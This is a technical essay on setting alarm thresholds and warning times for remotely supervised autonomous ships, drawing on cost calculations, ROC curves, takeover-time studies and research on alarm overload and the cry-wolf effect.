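The case for the probability limit is weaker. The cost rule would not raise an alarm about the quay, because the alarm costs €500 and averts an expected loss of only €160. There are still two reasons to raise it. A ship that ran a 2 per cent risk every ten minutes would hit something about three times a day, so a risk that high is a sign that the ship is no longer working as designed. The assumed loss could also be too low. If the scrape costs more than €31,250, perhaps because the quay needs repair as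 well, the alarm is worth raising.

A little algebra shows what the second limit does. At a probability of 0.01, the expected cost reaches €625 if the event costs €62,500. Raising the alarm when *either* limit is passed is therefore the same as using the cost limit alone and treating every event as if it cost at least €62,500:

p × max(L, €62,500) > €625.

Raising it only when *both* limits are passed treats every event as if it cost at most €62,500:

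p × min(L, €62,500) > €625.

Under the "both" rule, the ship in the fjord would not raise an alarm until the probability of collision reached 0.01, when the expected cost would be almost €16,000. The rule would prevent many false alarms, but only by giving a ferry disaster little more weight than a dented hull. This is hard to defend for a ship that meets passenger vessels. The "either" rule raises an alarm once the probability reaches its threshold, even if somebody has set the cost too low, but it also raises extra alarms about minor damage.

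How many alarms each rule adds or removes depends on how often the two limits agree. Suppose each limit alone gives a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent.

| Rule | Hit rate | Hit rate if the limits err independently | False-alarm rate | False-alarm rate if the limits err independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit alone | 90% | 90% | 3% | 3% |
| Either limit | 90–100% | 99% | 3–6% | 5.9% |
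| Both limits | 80–90% | 81% | 0–3% | 0.09% |

The independent figures, including the false-alarm rate of 0.09 per cent, assume that the two limits err independently. But both limits use probabilities from the same network, so real results should lie closer to those of one limit alone. If fog makes the network overestimate the chance of collision, the expected cost rises by the same factor, and both limits may give a false alarm together. A second condition would help more if it came from a separate source, such as a camera that checks whether the ferry has begun to turn.

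### Sliding along the curve and lifting it

A designer can compare thresholds by running the alarm on many encounters at each setting and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The resulting curve is called the receiver operating characteristic. At one end, the threshold is so high that the alarm never sounds, and both rates are zero. At the other end, the alarm sounds in every encounter, and both rates are 100 per cent. An alarm that sounds at random gives a straight line between the two ends. The further the curve bends above that line, the better the estimate separates encounters that need the supervisor from those that do not.

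The table gives points on two invented curves, one for an ordinary risk estimate and one for a better one. For each estimate, the risk scores form two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, one for encounters that need the supervisor and one for those that do not. The centres of these distributions are two standard deviations apart for the ordinary estimate and three for the better one. The alarm counts are for the watch from the first section, in which six ships together meet 60 crossing vessels.

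| False-alarm rate | False alarms per watch | Hit rate, ordinary estimate | Hit rate, better estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 | 93% | 99% |
| 16% | 10 | 84% | 98% |
| 7% | 4 | 70% | 94% |
| 2% | 1 | 48% | 83% |

Changing the threshold moves the alarm up or down a column. With the ordinary estimate, the designer can cut false alarms from 18 a watch to one, but the alarm then misses about half of the encounters in which the ship needs help. No threshold keeps both false alarms and misses low. Only a better estimate does that, and it moves the alarm to the last column, where the alarm catches about as many of these encounters with four false alarms a watch as it did before with 18.

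A better estimate needs information that distinguishes encounters that now look alike. In the network by Gezer and colleagues, for example, two encounters in the last time bin get the same score if all their other inputs match, so no threshold can separate them. Finer bins might raise the curve without new equipment. Multiplying every risk estimate by three would not change the curve, because the encounters would stay in the same order.

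The costs determine which point on the curve is best. Suppose, as before, that ships fail to resolve one crossing in a thousand, and that each failure ends in an average collision unless the supervisor steps in. Over a thousand crossings, one extra percentage point of false alarms means ten more alarms, which cost about €5,000. One extra percentage point of hits averts a hundredth of a collision on average, which is worth about €12,800 after subtracting the cost of the alarm. The designer should therefore keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra point of false alarms brings at least 0.39 points of hits.

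For the ordinary estimate, this gives a hit rate of 93 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent, the top row of the table. For the better estimate, the best threshold gives a hit rate of about 97 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 12 per cent, or seven false alarms a watch. So when the estimate improves, the company should choose a threshold that gives both more hits and fewer false alarms.

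Like the four-box tally in the first section, the curve does not account for timing. If the designer counts only alarms that come in time, the curve drops. It drops further as the required warning gets longer, because the ferry's position is easier to predict one minute ahead than ten.

### When the costs are wrong

The limit on probability is k/(e × L), so a tenfold error in the assumed loss changes the limit tenfold in the opposite direction. If an average collision cost €160,000 instead of €1.6 million, the limit would be 0.004, and the ship in the fjord would have no reason to call about the ferry, because the probability of 0.002 would be below the limit. If it cost €16 million, the limit would be 0.00004.

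An error of this size is easy to make, because the average depends mostly on rare disasters. If a disaster costs €500 million instead of €50 million, which is conceivable for a full passenger ferry, the average rises to about €10.6 million and the limit falls to 0.00006.

The cost of an alarm, k, is rarely measured, and even its order of magnitude is unclear. Five minutes of a supervisor's time, at €100 an hour, costs about €8. Most of the €500 must therefore come from something else, most plausibly the neglect of the other ships. On the assumptions above, the other five ships together need help about once in 20 watches, which gives a probability of about 0.0005 in any five minutes. If the supervisor is then too busy to respond, the company loses the €1,276,000 that a timely response would have averted, so the neglect costs about €660 per alarm. If a second alarm can interrupt the supervisor,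 the cost is much lower. Any value of k from €10 to €700 seems defensible, and the limit changes in proportion to k.

The value of k also depends on the number of alarms. Eighteen false alarms of five minutes each would take up 90 minutes of an eight-hour watch. At that rate alarms start to overlap, and the supervisor may trust them less, so k rises and e falls. If a company using the ordinary estimate found that its alarms cost €5,000 each, it would change the limit so that the false-alarm rate was about 5 per cent, or three a watch, and the hit rate would drop to 62 per cent. The designer therefore has to calculate the limit, work out how many alarms it produces, and check whether the assumed k and e still hold at that number.

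Some safety researchers object to the whole approach. EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, has published RBAT, a risk assessment method for autonomous ships that avoids multiplying probability by consequence because the probabilities are inherently hard to predict. RBAT instead uses the severity of the worst outcome and the effectiveness of the safeguards against it. An NTNU thesis, *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, also argues that accurate quantitative estimates are not feasible because data is scarce and the software is complex.

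Both works are about assessing designs, but their approach could also be used for an alarm. The ship might call the supervisor whenever a disaster is possible and only one working safeguard is left to prevent it. In the fjord, this rule would catch a failed radar without anyone having to estimate that the probability of collision is 0.002. It would probably miss a case in which every system works but the ferry and a fishing boat leave the ship no room to turn. Calling a safeguard "effective" also involves a rough judgment of probability, so the rule mostly makes the difficult estimate implicit instead of removing the need for it.

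The objection is a strong reason not to take €625 or 0.0004 literally. Errors in the estimates have less effect on a threshold chosen from the curve. If every estimate is three times too high, the curve stays the same, and a designer who wants a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent chooses a higher threshold to get it. But this method requires enough encounters in which the supervisor was really needed, and these occur in only one in a thousand crossings. The cost rule is most useful as a starting point and as a check that the chosen threshold does not imply an absurd price for an alarm or a collision.

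Uncertainty about an estimate is also a reason to call earlier. Suppose the ship's best estimate of the expected cost is €500, just below the threshold, but the true figure is equally likely to be a third of that, the same, or three times as much. The average of these is about €720, which is above the threshold. Overestimating and underestimating by the same factor don't cancel out, because tripling a figure adds more than dividing it by three removes. A ship that compares only its best estimate with the threshold will therefore call too late.

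### Now or in two minutes

The calculation so far compares an alarm now with no alarm at all, but the ship can also wait to see what the ferry does. Suppose the expected cost of €3,650 is an average over two possibilities: in nine cases out of ten the ferry turns away within two minutes and the danger disappears, and in the tenth it holds its course and the expected cost rises to €36,500.

An alarm now has an expected total cost of €1,230, as calculated above. Waiting costs nothing in nine cases out of ten and leads to a later alarm in the tenth. If the supervisor can then still avert 75 per cent of the loss, that case costs €500 + 0.25 × €36,500 = €9,625, or about €960 averaged over all ten. Waiting is then cheaper and spares the supervisor nine needless alarms. But if the two-minute delay cuts the averted share to 60 per cent, the average rises to €1,510, and an immediate alarm is cheaper.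 The two choices break even at about 68 per cent. The best threshold therefore depends on how quickly the supervisor's chance of preventing the accident falls with delay.

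## How much warning a remote supervisor needs

The ship in the fjord has to alert its supervisor to the ferry early enough to leave time for the supervisor to respond and then for the ship to turn.

### From the alarm to the turn

The table gives an invented time for each step, with the distance that the ship covers meanwhile at 12 knots.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm and the supervisor's order cross the data link | 2 s | 12 m |
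| The supervisor notices the alarm and turns to the right screen | 30 s | 185 m |
| The supervisor works out what is happening | 120 s | 740 m |
| The supervisor chooses a manoeuvre | 30 s | 185 m |
| The ship turns clear | 90 s | 555 m |
| Total | 272 s | about 1.7 km |

The alarm therefore has to sound when the ship is 1.7 km from the point where the tracks cross. An alarm three minutes before the collision would be 92 seconds late, and the order to turn would reach the ship two seconds after it hit the ferry.

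To avoid a collision, the ship has to start its turn at least 90 seconds beforehand. The time budget is the time between the alarm and the latest moment the ship can start that turn. An alarm three minutes before the collision leaves a time budget of only 90 seconds, but the link and the supervisor together need 182 seconds.

The link delay hardly matters in this example, as long as the link works. Understanding the situation takes the longest, so designers could save the most time there. If a better display halved that time to 60 seconds, the ship could travel another 370 m before raising the alarm.

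The 30 seconds allowed for noticing an alarm is enough only if the supervisor is free. Suppose they are already helping another ship, a task that takes five minutes in total, and they finish it before responding to a new alarm. The new alarm then goes unanswered for two and a half minutes on average, and the supervisor needs about seven minutes' warning, or 2.6 km.

### Response time and response deadline

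Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, compare the time a person needs with the time the ship can give them. They define two quantities for each operating situation:

- The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest time the operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act.
- The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself.

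The operator can safely be away from the controls only if

T_DL > T_MR.

In the fjord, T_MR, the time until the operator is ready to act, is 180 seconds. The designer has to add two seconds for the link, which the definition of T_MR does not mention. An alarm three minutes before the collision leaves 90 seconds until the deadline (T_DL), which is shorter than T_MR, so the condition fails. The deadline has to come while the ship can still turn away in time, because T_MR does not include the ship's own response time.

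An earlier paper, *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* (Rødseth, 2018), used a single quantity, the operator command latency (T_OCL). This is the longest time the system waits for the operator before it starts a fallback action. Any situation that needs the operator must stay safe for longer than T_OCL. The newer version, with T_MR and T_DL, suits alarm design better because a company can measure T_MR in its own staff, while the ship calculates T_DL during the voyage.

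Under what Rødseth and colleagues call partial automation, a ship can operate alone for a while but cannot calculate for how long, so operators must judge for themselves whether to leave the controls. Under constrained automation, the system can calculate this time limit and alert the operator before it is reached. A supervisor who relies on alarms therefore needs a ship with constrained automation. Rødseth expected such alerts to reduce the problems that arise when people lose track of the situation, but noted that he and his team had not studied the effect.

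Each of the ship's functions has its own deadline, and the shortest is the deadline for the whole ship (T_DL). If the batteries will last two hours but the supervisor has only 90 seconds to respond to a ferry, T_DL is 90 seconds.

In traffic, the word "shortest" in the definition of T_DL, taken literally, requires the ship to allow for the worst thing the ferry could do. Two vessels steering straight at each other at 12 knots each cover the 3.4 km between them in 272 seconds, so the ship would have to call the supervisor about every ferry within 3.4 km. A usable alarm has to assume a likely range of behaviour instead, which makes the deadline an estimate that can be wrong.

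### Takeover times at the desk

Most experiments on takeover time start with a person who is already at the controls. Shyshova and colleagues (2024) published first experimental results for highly automated inland vessels, which, according to Christensen and colleagues, suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. An alarm that gave only 20 seconds' warning would therefore often be late, even in an easy case.

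Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, tested 32 people in a simulator of an 8.4 m passenger ferry that crosses a canal in Trondheim. Half were licensed navigators and half regularly played computer games. The ferry stopped by itself for one boat, which left it in the path of another, and the participant had either 20 or 60 seconds to take control before the second boat hit the ferry. Some participants supervised one ferry in light traffic and others three in heavy traffic, and the system asked them to take over in only some of the trials. The table shows how often they took over before the collision.

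| Task | 20 seconds available | 60 seconds available |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, with a takeover request | 100% | 100% |
| One ferry, without a request | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, with a request | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, without a request | 0% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from few attempts, because the experiment spread 32 people over many combinations of conditions. Still, an explicit request clearly helped when time was short, and nobody supervising three ferries succeeded in 20 seconds without one.

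However, taking over before a collision is a low standard. Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the ferry still had enough room when the participant took over, which they defined as more than the combined length of the two vessels, or about 15 m. Their model gives a 69 per cent probability of meeting this standard with 60 seconds of warning and a 20 per cent probability with 20 seconds. In ten sessions the collision happened before the participant took over, and in three it happened afterwards.

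Navigators did no better than gamers. Participants who had watched the screens for 30 minutes were not significantly slower to take over than those who had watched for five, but 30 minutes is a small part of an eight-hour watch. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), which appears to describe the same experiment, also reports that participants performed worse when they had less time and when they had no decision support.

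The results probably understate how much warning a cargo ship's supervisor needs. The researchers told participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the takeover request, so noticing it took little time. The ferry also moved at 3 knots and needed far less room to manoeuvre than an 80 m ship at 12 knots. Remote operations centres that now supervise real ships could measure takeover times during daily work, though SINTEF reported none from its Oslofjord demonstration.

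### Takeover times when someone has to be called

Rødseth and colleagues give rough response times of one minute for someone who is away from the controls, awake but doing another task, and 20 minutes for crew who are asleep and have to come to the controls. They use these figures to classify ships and did not measure them.

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) used an online questionnaire to ask 47 qualified captains of ordinary merchant ships how long they need to understand a situation after an officer calls them to the bridge. A captain called from the cabin is in a similar position to a supervisor who has not been following a ship, because both must quickly understand a situation they did not see develop. Thirty-eight of the captains surveyed had received such calls in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers.

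| Situation | Average time to reach the bridge and understand the situation | Average time available |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 minutes | not asked |
| Routine calls in general | 6.1 minutes | not asked |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency call | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

The answers varied widely. Nine captains said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. The estimates had almost no correlation with experience. The estimates are recollections rather than measurements, and they come from a small group of people who chose to answer.

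The captains' times include the walk to the bridge. Wróbel and colleagues point out that studies that found times of around 20 seconds assume the person is already in the control room, and that a remote supervisor would probably sit close to the controls too. In this respect, the survey overstates the time a supervisor needs.

It may understate that time in another respect, because an officer on the bridge can explain the situation to the captain. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated this hand-over as effective, while only 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective and 11 called them ineffective. On a ship with nobody aboard, the supervisor has only the alarm and the screens. The 180 seconds assumed in the fjord are close to the captains' average in an emergency, but the survey does not confirm them, because nobody has shown that the time saved by not walking to the bridge offsets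 the time lost by not having an officer explain the situation.

### What makes shore operators intervene

Vessel traffic service operators already watch ships from shore without steering them. They monitor busy waters near ports and advise crewed ships by radio, while each captain remains responsible for the ship. In *Assisting anomaly detection in maritime shore-based operator work*, Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues (2025) held two workshops with Swedish operators to find out what prompts them to act. They then showed four shore-based operators a mock-up of a system that detects unusual movements and suggests what to do. Researchers controlled the mock-up from another station, so the study tested the idea rather than a working detector.

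The operators said they watch the chart lines that show each vessel's course and speed. They notice when a vessel's speed does not fit its size and type, or when it is in an odd position in the fairway. They also listen for slow or unclear radio messages, crews who do not repeat an instruction back, and two ships that misunderstand each other while agreeing how to pass. A risk model that uses only positions and speeds would miss these radio signs, which can appear before either ship changes course.

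In the mock-up, the grounding happened within two minutes of the start. The four evaluators wanted suggestions to cover the next 10 to 15 minutes. An operator has to compose a clear message, send it, and check that the crew has understood and is acting on it. A remote supervisor can give orders to the ship directly and should need less time for this, so the evaluators' figure can't be applied to remote supervision unchanged. At 12 knots, a ship travels 3.7 to 5.6 km in 10 to 15 minutes.

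The operators also asked for a replay of what had happened before the alert and an explanation of how the system had reached its assessment. Both requests concern the step that takes longest in the fjord. A supervisor who can replay the ferry's last few minutes does not have to reconstruct them from a still picture.

### Allowing for slow responses

An alarm timed for the average response comes too late for many of the slower ones. Suppose that the 182 seconds for the link and the supervisor are a median, so that half of all responses take longer. Suppose also that about two-thirds of responses take between 110 and 300 seconds, with the long delays more spread out than the short ones (a lognormal distribution). Adding 90 seconds for the turn gives these results:

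| Alarm before the collision | Chance that the ship turns in time | Distance at 12 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 180 s | 8% | 1.1 km |
| 230 s | 30% | 1.4 km |
| 272 s | 50% | 1.7 km |
| 367 s | 80% | 2.3 km |
| 504 s | 95% | 3.1 km |

The 272 seconds that seemed sufficient are enough only half the time. This is why Rødseth and colleagues define T_MR as a maximum, although human response times have no natural maximum. In practice, a company has to choose what percentage of responses the warning time should cover, such as 95, and decide what the ship does by itself when the supervisor takes longer.

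The table also shows that a two-minute delay, from 367 to 247 seconds before the collision, lowers the chance of a timely turn from 80 to 38 per cent. In the earlier example, waiting two minutes to see whether the ferry turns away was worthwhile only if the supervisor could still avert at least 68 per cent of the loss.

### Why earlier alarms are less accurate

An earlier alarm gives the supervisor more time but requires predicting further ahead. If an autonomous ship and a ferry each make 12 knots on courses at right angles, they are 2.4 km apart 272 seconds before they collide.

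A small measurement error causes a larger position error the further ahead the prediction extends. A 3-degree error in the ferry's measured course shifts its predicted position by about 19 m after one minute, 88 m after 272 seconds and 290 m after 15 minutes. Since the ship is 80 m long, the error at 272 seconds can make a collision look like a near miss, or the reverse.

The ferry's crew may also change their minds. Rødseth and colleagues write that it is generally impossible to know what the person steering another ship will do in a complex situation. A system can predict the probable outcome, but acting on that prediction may carry too much risk. Suppose the ferry has a 10 per cent chance of changing course or speed in any given minute. The probability that it changes neither is then 90 per cent over one minute, 62 per cent over 272 seconds and 21 per cent over 15 minutes. Most changes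 probably make the encounter safer, since the ferry's crew also want to avoid a collision. An early alarm will therefore often sound for an encounter that the ferry was about to resolve.

The coarse time bins in the network by Gezer and colleagues would be another handicap, because they put 272 seconds and ten minutes in the same bin.

Some hazards arise too late for any threshold to give enough warning. At 12 knots, a ferry that leaves a berth 1 km from the crossing point gets there in under three minutes. Praetorius and colleagues left blackouts and other technical failures out of their analysis of Swedish incidents because an operator ashore would probably not have been able to warn the crew in time. Where T_DL cannot exceed T_MR, the supervisor has to be at the controls before the hazard appears. Rødseth and colleagues do this in their example voyage from Orkanger to Trondheim by assigning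 navigation in port and in dense traffic to the operator. In the fjord, an alert could call for the supervisor's full attention shortly before the ship reaches the ferry route, whether or not a ferry is in sight.

### The price of waiting

A designer choosing between an early and a late alarm has to weigh the extra damage from the late alarm against the false alarms it avoids. For example, a supervisor watching six ships covers 5,000 ten-minute periods in about 17 eight-hour watches. In this example, one of those periods would end in an average collision, with a loss of €1,595,000, and both alarms would detect it.

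| | Early alarm | Late alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss averted | 80% | 30% |
| Loss averted | €1,276,000 | €478,500 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms | 50 | 15 |

Waiting adds €797,500 of expected loss and saves 35 false alarms. It pays only if each false alarm costs more than €797,500 / 35, or about €22,800. In general, the break-even cost of a false alarm is

k* = (e₁ − e₂) × p × L / (f₁ − f₂),

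where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of the loss that the early and late alarms avert, f₁ and f₂ are their false-alarm rates, p is the probability of a collision in one period, and L is the loss. At the €500 per alarm assumed earlier, waiting would save €17,500 and cost more than 45 times as much.

All these inputs are invented. If collisions were ten times rarer, the average loss ten times smaller, or the difference in false-alarm rates ten times larger, the break-even cost would fall to about €2,280, still well above €500. All three changes together would lower it to about €23, and waiting would then cost less.

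Changing only the share of the loss that the late alarm averts can reverse the result. If that share were 79 per cent instead of 30, waiting would add only about €16,000 to the loss, and the break-even cost would be €456 per alarm. At €500 per alarm, waiting is cheaper only if it lowers the averted share by less than about 1.1 percentage points.

Assuming that both alarms detect the collision favours the early one, because collisions are harder to predict from farther away. But the early alarm would avert less loss than the late one only if it missed more than 60 per cent of collisions. Even then, a ship that fails to predict a collision early can still raise the alarm later.

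The share of collisions averted depends mainly on how response times are distributed. With the distribution assumed above, and if a late response averts nothing, the early alarm sounds 367 seconds before the collision and the late one 230 seconds before. If nearly every supervisor responded within 60 seconds, both alarms would come early enough, and the designer could choose the later, more accurate one. The evidence on response times comes mostly from short simulator trials and captains' memories. Before setting the alarm by this calculation, a company would therefore have to time its own supervisors, on its own screens and with the number of ships they will watch.

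## How many needless alarms there are and what they do to the supervisor

The comparison of early and late alarms relied on the assumption that the supervisor answers every alarm, even after many that needed no action. Whether this is realistic depends on how many alarms are needless and how people respond after hearing many of them.

### Why most alarms will be needless

The six ships in the example go through 864 ten-minute periods a day (144 each). If one period in 5,000 needs the supervisor, that is about one every six days. The table compares a low alarm threshold with a high one.

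| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Needless alarms | 8.6 a day | 0.9 a day |
| Justified alarms | one every 6 days | one every 7 days |
| Share of alarms that are justified | 2% | 14% |
| Misses | one every 116 days | one every 29 days |

With the low threshold, 98 of every 100 alarms are needless, even though the system raises an alarm in only 1 of every 100 periods that don't need the supervisor. These quiet periods are 5,000 times as common as periods that need help, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more needless alarms than justified ones. At a hit rate of 95 per cent, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.019 per cent for half of the alarms to be justified.

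If three supervisors share the day in eight-hour watches, each gets a justified alarm about once every 18 watches and about 53 needless ones in between. The high threshold produces about six needless alarms for each justified one, but makes misses four times as frequent.

Under the costs assumed earlier, the low threshold is still better. The high threshold avoids 300 needless alarms for each extra miss, which saves €150,000, but each of those misses costs the €1,276,000 that a timely response would have averted. This result holds only if the supervisor still answers the justified alarm after 53 needless ones.

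Both columns also optimistically assume a risk estimate that separates the two kinds of period more sharply than either of the invented estimates used earlier to compare thresholds. The better of those had a hit rate of 94 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent. At these rates, the six ships would raise 60 needless alarms a day, and about one alarm in 370 would be justified.

### Alarm loads on crewed ships

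No autonomous fleet has published counts of this kind, but crewed ships have many alarms. Schliemann-Haug (2024) studied them in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, written for Lloyd's Register, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. The study surveyed 65 officers on 15 ships run by ten companies. Observers on the bridges of two modern sister passenger ships also recorded every alarm during two overnight voyages in calm weather.

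| Voyage | Time observed | Bridge alarms | Alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minorca to Mallorca | 15 h 49 min | 352 | 22 |
| La Palma to Tenerife | 15 h 42 min | 105 | 7 |
| Strait of Gibraltar | 2 h 41 min | 163 | 61 |

The ship bound for Mallorca used the radar and chart settings that the company prescribed, while its sister ship used looser settings that the captain ordered. The looser settings probably account for part of the threefold difference, but the Mallorca ship also had a longer harbour entrance and slightly more traffic. Alarms on both ships were most frequent near ports and in busy water, where the officers had the least time to deal with them. In the Strait of Gibraltar, the officers on watch guessed afterwards that they had heard 50 to 70 alarms, less than half the true number, so supervisors' estimates are a poor substitute for counting alarms.

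Engine rooms produce even more alarms. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025), a conference paper from the same project, analysed more than 40 million logged events from the machinery of 11 ships. Three cruise ships, built years apart at different yards, averaged between about 1,850 and 2,500 engine-room alarms a day, and one of them had about 22,500 on its worst day. The number of alarms in a ship's busiest ten minutes ranged from 21 on a product tanker to 4,691 on a cruise ship. The researchers had picked ships with good safety records, so the rest of the world's fleet may well be worse.

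A few faults cause many of the alarms. The ten most frequent alarms made up between 12 and 90 per cent of the total, depending on the ship. On one cruise ship, the top ten had produced nearly half of the alarms in the six months before a researcher visited. The researcher spent seven days with the engineers tracing the causes. They dealt with six of the ten, and the owner later dealt with the other four. Some remedies were as simple as topping up a tank, but some causes took days to find. Two valves, for example, had been mounted wrongly, so their controllers worked in reverse, and turning off the resulting alarms would have hidden the defect.

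The chemical tanker may be a better comparison for an uncrewed cargo ship than the cruise ship, which has lifts, spa pools and refrigerators that the cargo ship lacks. Three alarms went off in the tanker's engine control room during an eight-hour visit that included a departure and an arrival. Even at that rate, six ships would send 54 machinery alarms a day ashore, on top of the alarms about risk.

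### How many of those alarms were needless

Schliemann-Haug asked the officers to think of the ten most typical alarms in normal operation and sort them by how they responded to each. The officers said they acted on 29 per cent, watched something closely after 21 per cent, found 27 per cent useful to know, and read and quickly forgot the remaining 23 per cent. In the late 1990s, a British survey of 96 operators in chemical plants and power stations had found that almost the same share, 26 per cent, needed action.

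By the definition used here, 71 per cent of these alarms would be nuisances because they needed no action. But 84 per cent of the officers also said that most or all of their alarms were useful. Watching something closely is also a response, and it may be the right one for a remote supervisor. The figures are also based on the alarms that officers remembered and do not count how often each one sounded. An earlier study counted 370 engine-room alarms on a 40-hour cruise-ship voyage and found that 42 per cent needed no intervention.

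Roughly 30 to 60 per cent of alarms on crewed ships led to action, depending on the method. The supervisor in the example would find 2 per cent of alarms justified, or 14 per cent with the high threshold. Crews therefore developed their habits with far more believable alarms than the supervisor would get.

### What the crews did about them

Every ship that Schliemann-Haug visited had muffled at least some of its alarm buzzers, and one had manually suppressed 70 alarms. Engineers often silenced an alarm without acknowledging it, because on their systems this stopped it from sounding again when the fault came back. On some ships, one person spent the whole arrival acknowledging alarms. One bridge officer said, "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe." In the Strait of Gibraltar, the officers looked out of the windows while a quartermaster went round muting the panels.

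These ways of coping are sensible for someone who can see the sea, but a remote supervisor who mutes the alarms cannot look out of a window instead.

On one of the passenger ships, needless alarms affected how the officers responded to a real fire. A fire detector in the galley went off whenever the staff steam-cleaned the room, and the officers estimated that 99 per cent of its alarms were needless. One night, while an observer was on the bridge, it sounded twice within a minute because a pot was on fire. The officers at first assumed that the cleaning had set it off again, and looked for confirmation before they acted.

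The other incident happened on a ferry that charged her batteries from the shore. The battery alarm came up at almost every charge, usually for overheating, and the manufacturer said the batteries were working within their approved limits. The alarm on the bridge gave no details. To find out more, the captain had to leave the helm and send the only engineer, who was busy with cars and passengers, to a panel below the car deck. The two officers said they could not do this at every charge. One day a battery module overheated and caught fire. They found out when the extinguishing system went off, after the ship had left the berth. She lost half her systems but got back to harbour, and nobody was hurt.

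The ferry's alarm was hard to believe and hard to check. If the helm had displayed the battery temperature, the captain could have checked the alarm at a glance, even after a hundred needless ones. Remote supervisors depend on the data the ship sends, so they may be unable to check an alarm that arrives without the readings that triggered it.

### How many alarms one person can manage

The process industry has limits for the number of alarms. The best-known work on the subject is EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by an association of equipment users, and the international standard IEC 62682 is partly based on it. According to the standard, as reproduced by Schliemann-Haug, about 144 alarms a day for each operator's console are very likely to be acceptable, and about 288 are the most that an operator can manage. These limits equal one and two alarms every ten minutes. The three cruise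 ships had six to nine times the upper limit. The six autonomous ships, with fewer than nine alarms a day, would be far below the lower limit.

This comparison is too kind to the ships. EEMUA 191 gives a simple formula for the share of an operator's time that alarms take up:

W = R × T,

where R is the average rate of alarms and T is the average time needed to deal with one. An alarm every minute that takes 30 seconds to handle uses half of the operator's time. If a remote supervisor needs five minutes for each alarm, as assumed earlier, 144 alarms a day also use half of the time, and 288 use all of it. The 8.6 alarms in the example take 43 minutes out of 24 hours, or 3 per cent. The 60 alarms a day from the weaker estimate would take 21 per cent.

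There are two other reasons not to apply the limit directly. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues point out that the standard was written mostly for control rooms where somebody supervises one plant continuously. That person already knows what the plant was doing before the alarm. Someone watching six ships has to work it out for each new alarm, which is the slowest step in the fjord. Process alarms also usually leave more time. Specialists told Schliemann-Haug that they typically require ten minutes for a response, and others report that an alarm allowing less than five rarely passes design review. The ferry alarm in the fjord allowed 272 seconds, including the turn.

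Alarms also come in bursts, which a daily average doesn't show. Under the standard, an alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes. One 20-year-old cargo ferry spent only 0.42 per cent of its time in floods, but its engineers still went through 218 of them in a year, and the largest brought 282 alarms in ten minutes. After a fire aboard the ferry Stena Scandica, the crew took about 45 minutes to notice that the emergency switchboard had no power, because they had overlooked the alarm for it among so many others. The ship then lost all power and drifted for hours.

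If fog settles over the fjord while one supervisor is watching six ships there, the estimated risk rises on all of them, and all six may raise alarms within a minute. If the supervisor spends five minutes on each, the last ship waits 25 minutes for an answer, though the daily total of alarms might still look acceptable.

Engineers on some crewed ships work more like a remote supervisor, leaving the engine room unattended and responding when an alarm sounds. On five such ships, Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found that the share of nights without an alarm between 10 pm and 6 am ranged from 6 to 70 per cent. A single alarm is enough to wake someone, so the number of quiet nights may matter more to a person on call than the daily total of alarms.

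### Experiments on alarms that are often wrong

The 43 minutes a day that needless alarms take up matter less than the doubt they create. Psychologists call this doubt the cry-wolf effect. Schliemann-Haug cites an experiment, from a review of alarm research for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in which people did a decision task with alarms that were false at different rates. The more often the alarms were false, the longer people waited before looking for the fault, and the less effort they put into the search. Under time pressure they asked for confirmation, as the officers did with the galley fire.

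People may also stop responding altogether. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding hand-and-eye task while alarms interrupted them. Either 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students matched how often they responded to the share of true alarms, so when a quarter were true, they responded to roughly a quarter. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none.

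Matching is a poor strategy when a miss is far worse than a needless response, as it is in the fjord. But a supervisor who has just dealt with 53 needless alarms notices only the time they took.

*Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when it does not. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. A supervisor with low compliance is slow to respond when a ship raises an alarm, while one with low reliance keeps checking the five ships that have not raised one and has less attention left for anything else.

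Earlier work had suggested that the two effects were separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, with 32 students who did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for failures. The aid tended to give false alarms for some students and to miss failures for others. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and harmed overall performance more. This makes sense if people judge the whole system by the errors they notice, since a false alarm is hard to overlook.

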